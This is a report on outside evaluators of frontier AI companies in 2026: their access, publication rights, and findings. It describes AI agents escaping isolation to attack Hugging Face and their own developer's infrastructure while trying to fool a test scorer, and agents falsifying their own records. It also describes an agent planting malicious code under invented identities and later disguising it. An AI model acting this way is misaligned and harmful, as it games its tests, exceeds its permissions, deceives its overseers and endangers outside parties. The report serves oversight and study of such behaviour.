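A delay at the frontier directly helps safety work that takes time almost regardless of money. A company has to receive, install and check new computing systems before it can move its model weights onto them. Trials that measure whether a model helps people do dangerous laboratory work last as long as the laboratory work does. Hospitals and power companies need months to repair flaws that a model finds in a day, and legislatures and diplomats take even longer to act.

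Other work depends more on staff and computing power. A company can fix 18,000 security issues faster if it assigns more engineers, which is partly what Anthropic did. It can also look for rare faults by running many copies of a model at once, which fits a month's worth of use into a few days. A delay helps with this work if it frees people and computers from building the next model, but it helps very little if the company moves them to other commercial work.

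Alignment research is harder to classify, because its progress may depend on new ideas. Amodei expects researchers to find many of them by studying today's models. Anthropic's waiting period gives safety researchers a small head start, because they may use each new model immediately while capability researchers must wait. Pachocki also expects AI to speed up alignment and monitoring, but he doubts they will speed up as much as pretraining might. He thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If he is right, a few weeks' head start would not be enough, and developers would need a limit that stays in place until the monitoring works.

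One objection to any delay, and to a cap on training, is that computing power accumulates in the meantime. If computing power accounts for about half of AI progress, as the older talk's estimate implies, a one-year halt to research that did not restrict chip purchases would delay frontier models by only about six months. The first large training run after the halt would bring the other six months' progress at once. Researchers would have had a full year to study the old models, but less time than usual to adjust to each new level of ability.

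The objection is much weaker against a short delay than against a long halt, because few chips arrive in six weeks. Its strength also depends on the kind of limit. Under a threshold based on perplexity, a developer with twice as many chips would reach the threshold sooner but would still need the required safeguards before crossing it. The extra chips would still make waiting more expensive, and each new data centre would increase the temptation to cross early. A developer could reduce that pressure by using the new capacity to serve customers or run safety experiments, but outsiders would need access to its computing records to confirm that it had done so.

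## What outside evaluators are allowed to see and publish

Evaluators can see computing records, like most evidence of what happens inside a company, only if the developer agrees, and for years developers agreed to little. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a forum post from METR, warns readers not to think that the group had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. Its tests of those models were informal pilots under nondisclosure agreements, and METR did not claim to be providing oversight.

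### A ladder of access

Access works roughly like a ladder, in which each rung lets an evaluator answer questions that the rungs below leave open.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, which any customer can use. It shows how the finished product behaves, for example whether it refuses to help someone grow a pathogen. If it does refuse, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Evaluators can also fail to bring out a model's full abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) observes that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots. An agent needs a harness, the software that gives it tools and lets it work over many steps, and a poor harness makes the agent seem less capable than it is.

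Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone could do with it after stealing the weights or finding a jailbreak. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and a guide to setting up its Codex harness. Testing such versions is more dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the boundaries of the test.

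The next level of access covers the model's raw chain of thought and its training checkpoints. An evaluator who reads the reasoning can see whether the model suspected a test or decided to cheat, if it wrote those thoughts down. With checkpoints, the evaluator can set the same task at several points in training and find out when a fault appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on how models change during post-training. As reinforcement learning went on, the models increasingly favoured what the grader preferred over what the user had asked for, a trend that testing only the finished model could not have shown.

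Training data and records help explain why a fault appeared. If a model cheats, the transcripts of its training attempts show whether the grader rewarded cheating. Logs of internal use show whether employees have encountered the same fault in real work.

The highest level of access includes staff and their internal discussions, which an evaluator needs to judge whether a company follows its own rules. A file may record that a safety review took place before employees began using a model, but the people involved know whether anyone read the results. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots.

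Evaluators may be unable to publish much of what they see. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI testing the system that monitors its agents. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal any redactions.

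Anthropic had been more open in March, when it let METR read its full report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) judged the redactions in the public version against four criteria and tried to mark where its own conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. In May METR (2026) published a review saying that Anthropic's analysis of the risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, and METR thought the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk. When a developer allows critical reviews to be published, the public has a reason to believe the favourable ones.

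### Bargaining over publication

In September Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to two people familiar with the talks, both Anthropic and OpenAI privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

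Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions.

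OpenAI had been stricter in June. METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol opens with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of the text. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit METR's September summary on Claude Opus 5.5, but METR approved the final version. Final approval matters because a company that can only suggest edits has to persuade the evaluator to accept them.

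The companies fear that evaluators will leak trade secrets to competitors. They have discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The worry about leaks is reasonable, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and later probed its systems. METR believed that nobody had reached sensitive information.

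The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might make a model cheaper to build but its reasoning harder to read. A rival would want to know about the method, and so would anyone trying to judge whether the developer can still monitor the model.

On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would let employees speak without a manager listening. A report published after the developer has replaced the model comes too late to affect many decisions.

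METR also wanted evaluators to be able to run experiments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR's request for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". That would include training code and the company's simulation tools. An evaluator with these could repeat and vary part of a developer's work instead of relying on the developer's account of the result.

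### Anthropic's three tiers

A day after METR's proposal, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff employee-like access, along with company hardware and office space. Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

Each exclusion limits what METR can learn. Without customer data, METR cannot independently check how often people misuse Claude. Privilege protects confidential legal advice, so METR would have to reconstruct an incident without reading what Anthropic's lawyers wrote about it. The architecture, or network design, affects how much a model can work out without writing its reasoning down, which matters to an evaluator who relies on reading that reasoning.

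Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question these publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. For example, METR could write that a redaction removed evidence important to its conclusion. The first test of this arrangement came in November, when Anthropic redacted part of METR's report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research.

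METR's access is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. In the lowest tier, evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. The highest tier has similar publication rights and adds employee-like access.

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

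Faculty, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, is to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behave as intended. But Anthropic described all its partnerships other than METR's as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights, so the label "embedded evaluator" is a poor guide to what an evaluator can see.

Anthropic requires new evaluators to get its approval before publishing reports, on the grounds that they first have to learn how its models work and establish a working relationship with the company. New evaluators can misread results, but if Anthropic approved nine favourable reports and blocked a critical one, the public would see only the favourable ones and might never hear that the other existed.

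### OpenAI's four assessments

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November assign each assessor a particular subject. According to ITPro, the resources available include model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, but each assessor's access depends on what it and OpenAI agree the work requires.

Apollo Research has the largest assignment whose terms are public. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, examining whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. If all six work full time, that is two person-years, compared with the three weeks two people spent on METR and Redwood's summer exercise. Apollo will publish one report on what the training process rewards and another on its remaining questions, and each will list what Apollo could not assess.

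METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and look for bad behaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints and read the records of the model's attempts. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR proposed in October. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled what it will cover.

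Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work. Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (finding a way to score well without doing the task). Thezvi reports that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A second assessment of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would bring Transluce closer to auditing the company.

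Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish some of what it learns.

Under an unusual rule in its terms, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was off for a weekend, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found proof elsewhere, perhaps in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declined and Apollo found no proof, Apollo could say that OpenAI refused an attestation and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but it could not repeat what the engineer said.

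Some rule of this kind makes sense, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. The rule works well for events that leave a record Apollo can read, but badly for a conversation in which a manager told staff to ignore a warning, because OpenAI may then be the only party able to confirm a fact that embarrasses it.

NPR reports that if someone whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee therefore cannot discuss a concern with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to additional people.

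The table sets METR's terms at Anthropic beside those of OpenAI's pilots.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six METR staff | Six Apollo staff for four months; Transluce for six weeks |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | A subject agreed with each assessor |
| Access | Internal systems, much as for the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, checkpoints, data and records |
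| Off limits | Customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack; from Apollo, also material that OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Employees | Staff interviews are part of the access Anthropic promised | Apollo may speak to approved staff, and needs attestation or independent proof to publish what they say |
| Control over findings | No veto | OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable |
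| Redactions | Narrowly defined; METR may question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain how its loss affects the conclusions |

Anthropic and OpenAI handle redactions fairly similarly. Apollo uses the term "meta-transparency" for its freedom to describe the limits of its own work. METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose redactions at OpenAI in the summer. The companies differ more in how freely evaluators can investigate. METR can follow a lead from one Anthropic system to another, whereas an assessor at OpenAI may find that its agreement doesn't cover the next document.

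### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's pilots

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic on embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Von Arx told NPR that OpenAI's assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. These limits leave the assessors with less access than a real employee has. Thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

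Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, recalled outside auditors bargaining over small improvements in access. When he asked colleagues why the bargaining was happening at all, given Altman's public promises, nobody had a good answer.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI's published protocols also cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and "cool off" periods (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

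A narrow assignment has advantages. Apollo's four claims are public, so readers will be able to see whether its reports address them. Jacob Krell's criticism of Anthropic's arrangement also supports OpenAI's case. He told Global Security Mag that employee-level access brings an employee-level volume of documents, and that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with it. A team with one well-defined question can ignore most of that material.

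A narrow assessment can miss a problem that nobody thought to include, and OpenAI has a say in what each assessor includes. The company's arguments could justify starting small, but Altman's pledge was about how much evaluators would see, and the pilots do not meet it. Nathan Calvin, who called METR's assignment extremely narrow, still thought the four projects were a reasonable first step towards broader ones.

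When OpenAI announced the pilots, it presented them as support for its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is one page long and does not say how developers should conduct independent evaluations, so it is much easier to satisfy than a promise of employee-like access.

### What Google, Meta and xAI have agreed to

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the accord, but none appears to have announced an embedded evaluator by early December 2026. Google and Meta did, however, join Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study, from 16 February to 16 March, of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says each company provided access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR said that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies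 had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

That gave METR an intermediate level of access at four competing companies and let it study the same kind of risk at all of them. Embedded evaluators see far more of one developer, but nobody can use their reports to compare companies unless rivals admit embedded evaluators on similar terms.

Meta also had Apollo Research test its Muse Spark model. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists sabotage, evaluation awareness and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test) among the subjects of that assessment, dated 26 May. xAI has done less in public. METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it model access and tokens for its work, but not among those that joined its pilot risk assessments.

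### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, and both work in the company's offices, read its records and question its staff. But American bank examiners have legal authority to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank cannot limit them to one department or a list of approved employees. If a developer refuses to hand over a document, METR or Apollo can at most make the refusal public.

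A federal statute lets a bank show privileged documents to its regulators without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. Anthropic has no such protection with METR, so sharing a lawyer's advice could expose that advice in a later lawsuit. Its exclusion of privileged information is therefore easier to defend than it first appears, and Anthropic could not safely remove it simply by choosing to share more.

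Regulators can also act on what examiners find by ordering a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fining it or removing its executives. In February 2018, after a scandal over fake customer accounts, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it had improved its risk management. The limit lasted until June 2025. A comparable order to a frontier developer might freeze the computing power it uses for training until its safeguards improved. No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI can give such an order, or even delay a training run. METR and Redwood, for example, could not make OpenAI delay its October restart until they had verified its repairs.

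Evaluators can publish their findings, a freedom that bank examiners mostly lack. Bank regulators keep examination reports and ratings confidential, and the public usually learns of a problem only when it leads to a formal order. That secrecy does little to weaken supervision, because the officials who can act on a finding have read all of it. METR and Apollo have to persuade customers, investors, lawmakers or the developer itself to act, so a redaction can remove the evidence that would have persuaded them.

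## What two outside investigations found in 2026

Two investigations published in 2026 show what evaluators can learn inside a company and how much of it they can share. In one, METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the other, METR and Redwood Research examined why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

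METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

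Some of the data covered models that nobody outside Anthropic could use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training runs finished in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR saw their benchmark scores but did not have unrestricted access to the models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR therefore relied largely on Anthropic's own measurements.

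This work was separate from Anthropic's embedded-evaluator programme and began well before it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, as saying that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, while the October agreement allows only narrowly defined redactions. The heavy redactions in the November report are therefore poor evidence of how that agreement will work.

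### The capability index

To compare models from 2024 with models from 2026, METR used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't distinguish models well once they answer nearly every question correctly, because their scores can hardly rise.

The statistical model behind Epoch's index gives each AI model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

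expected benchmark score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

METR then compared how many points per year Anthropic's models gained before and after October 2025. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score from any developer began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. That earlier acceleration does not explain METR's result, because the baseline for METR's overall comparison runs from March 2024 to October 2025, almost entirely after the change.

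The index is a limited measure of progress because most of its benchmarks contain tasks with answers that a program can check, while real research is often harder to grade. A ratio of growth rates is also valid only if a point means the same at the top of the scale as lower down. METR found some evidence of error in the other direction as well, with growth in the index sometimes understating the growth in models' practical effects.

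### How much faster

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before then.

| Comparison | Recent rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, released and unreleased | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

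The 95% interval covers the statistical uncertainty in one method of calculation. Other reasonable choices widen the range, and its lower end, 1.1, would mean that Anthropic barely sped up.

The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR set out two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, making its recent growth look faster than it was, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would mean the rivals' scores are the misleading ones.

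Including the unreleased models changed the estimate only modestly. Anthropic had already published its own estimates, which according to thezvi were at least 1.5 in the system card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. The unreleased models had a larger effect on the argument because they kept improving at the faster rate. This makes it much less likely that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

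Thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR explained that such a result would be surprising because research tends to bring diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. After seeing the internal evidence, most of the METR staff on the project thought the pace had roughly doubled, but they still disagreed among themselves.

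### How much of it AI caused

METR guessed, partly by elimination, that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%. Computing power for training had been growing for years, so it could explain faster progress only if its growth had sped up. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled this out.

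That only partly answers the sceptics who pointed to Anthropic's spending on computing power. A company also uses computing power to serve customers and run experiments. More experiments or more staff could help it find better methods even if its training runs grew no faster than before. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025, and that AI's share had grown since then.

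The positive evidence came from interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff. METR concluded that these pointed to AI roughly doubling the pace of progress, mainly by assisting researchers rather than by working alone. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR called its judgement substantially uncertain, so the 80% is better read as "most of the increase" than as a measurement.

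Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported far larger gains. They said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR gave these figures little weight as a measure of overall progress because they came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it had found in May that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

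People may also be describing their speed rather than the value of their work, which matters more. In a METR (2026) survey on the use of AI tools, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR had tentative reasons to think that even these answers were too high.

A twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a much smaller gain overall. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work in a research project 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, as slow as before. The project then takes about half its former time:

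0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

The employees could therefore be right about the tasks they had in mind even if Anthropic's progress only doubled. METR did not know which tasks those were, so it could not infer the pace of the whole company from their answers.

In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, had already reached a similar number from public figures. Anthropic had said that its staff were merging eight times as much code as they used to, and from this he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed with him. A researcher's output is also only one of the things that determine how fast models improve. With access to internal scores, METR could estimate the improvement directly instead of inferring it from the volume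 of code.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR replaced the missing material with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

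McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up could show others how to go faster. He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

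His argument is reasonable, because if faster AI research is dangerous, then instructions for speeding it up are dangerous too. But those details are also very valuable to Anthropic commercially, so the company has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to redact them, and outsiders cannot tell which one led to a particular redaction.

The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have read it differently. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

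METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would significantly hold back Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. This is one of the most important claims in the report because it suggests the acceleration could continue. But METR's view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it said it was not confident in its latest view. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot see what changed METR's mind or judge whether it might change again.

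### The public and private August reports

METR could also compare what Anthropic had told the public in August with what it had written privately. In its public Risk Report, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026).

Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version's central estimate as just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

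The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, but it matters because a doubling of overall progress is part of the test for automated research in Anthropic's own policy. Anthropic told the public that the factor was below two, while privately thinking it might have crossed that threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In November, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that, on her reading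 of METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out Anthropic's doubt. Anthropic's reason for its redactions in November is a poor defence of that omission, because a competitor learns almost nothing useful from knowing that Anthropic is unsure whether AI has doubled its pace. However, Anthropic showed METR the private version and did not use its redaction right to suppress the comparison.

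### The break-in at Hugging Face

The second investigation concerned a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents. On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, to attempt a set of hacking tasks. It had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. It meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but some of them got around both restrictions. From 11 July agents attacked Hugging Face, and they later broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

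OpenAI later interrupted some of its training and hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its findings. It also invited in METR staff members Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and Greenblatt, a METR contractor. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident and the outside investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

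METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits for its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave METR more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and raw chains of thought. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

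The investigators were supposed to make only one visit. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data in their first report, and again after they wrote in their second that the data were incomplete. The extra visits corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, the investigators had thought one recurring label referred to a stage in the agents' project, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

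### Why the agents did it

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers to their test.

Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents given one often looked for a way to cheat, and some discovered while doing so that they could leave messages for other agents. The agents came to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained a result as well as whether they had it. They therefore looked for a general way to fool it, and their search for clues led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how results were obtained.

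About 1,200 agents used the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The investigators found that the agents coordinated. One agent handed out about 10% of all assignments while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be from about 17% to 48%, but even 17% would mean that one agent influenced many others.

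Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. Together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Many joined the attack even though their reasoning showed they recognised it was outside their assignment.

This evidence suggests that a developer who tests one agent at a time could miss misbehaviour that depends on hundreds of agents sharing what they learn. But the 1,200 agents were a small minority of those OpenAI launched, and the investigators analysed only agents that had used the message board. Their results therefore do not show how the others behaved, or whether some found the board and did not use it.

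### Limits of the Hugging Face evidence

The conclusions about motive rest mainly on what the agents wrote while they worked, which may leave out part of what influenced them. Some agents had also tampered with their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. The data were also missing a fraction of the agents' communications.

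There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read in the time available, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis and described those agents as often unreliable. Rough counts, such as 700 attackers, can still be about right despite many individual errors, but a finding that depends on interpreting a few messages is less reliable.

The scope that the investigators agreed with OpenAI excluded several important questions: earlier incidents during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of the incident, and its planned repairs. They also did not confirm the claims in OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before publication. OpenAI used their work in its own analysis, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than if each side had worked alone.

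### What the reports added, and what remains on trust

OpenAI's report quoted almost none of the agents' reasoning. The outside investigators published thirty raw excerpts and paraphrased others, so readers could see some of the evidence for the investigators' account of the motive. They had sent OpenAI more than a hundred such excerpts in a private report, but the company limited how many they could publish to protect its intellectual property. METR said that, apart from exceptions it marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions.

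METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and said that this concern had affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. It stood by the substance of its findings, but readers have to trust that these decisions changed only the tone and the detail.

METR was able to investigate a broad question at Anthropic and publish an unwelcome answer. It gave the public the first outside estimate based on the company's unreleased models, and it revealed that Anthropic had privately thought a doubling plausible. But readers must rely almost entirely on METR's judgment about what caused the acceleration and whether anything will soon slow it down.

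At OpenAI, the investigators could show more of their evidence but investigated a narrower question. Readers can judge for themselves some of the reasoning that led agents to attack another company. But they have to rely on OpenAI and the advisers it hired to learn how those agents compromised OpenAI's own systems, and whether its repairs would stop the agents from doing it again.

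## What tests of a model can and cannot show

The investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI worked from company records, but outside evaluators more often get only a model, which they test for a few weeks before its release.

A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) illustrates the method and its risks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran AI agents on hacking challenges 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI was comparing a new set of challenges with an existing one, but evaluators who test a model before release follow much the same steps.

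### The steps of a test

An evaluator starts by choosing a threat. The main ones, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. The evaluator must also decide whether to test what a model can do or whether it would misbehave. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* calls the first kind of test a capability evaluation and the second an alignment evaluation. The July runs were meant to measure hacking ability, and produced their evidence about behaviour by accident.

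The evaluator then builds tasks that stand in for the threat. In the cyber tasks described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model must find a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system. Each task's scope and rules allow the model to attack some machines but not others. In July the flags were in cyber ranges, which are simulations of realistic networks.

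AISI wanted to elicit the most the models could do, so it switched off the developers' safety classifiers. It also gave the agents access to the open internet, which a human attacker would have.

A program can score a run by checking whether the agent found the flag, but someone has to read the transcript to find out whether the agent broke the rules to get there. After the July runs, AISI used automated scanning and expert reading to catalogue 19 actions outside the scope of the test.

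Finally, the evaluator judges what the score implies outside the test. A model that can take over a simulated network may still fail against alert defenders, and its safeguards may stop most customers from using it for such attacks. The test doesn't measure either possibility, so the evaluator needs other evidence.

### What the agents did in July

In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. Its security staff noticed data leaving through an anonymity network on 28 July and ended all the runs within an hour.

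The test conditions differed from ordinary use. Evaluators had commonly tested these models with the classifiers off, but customers do not get them that way. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the intended scope. The faulty instructions only partly explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

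| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

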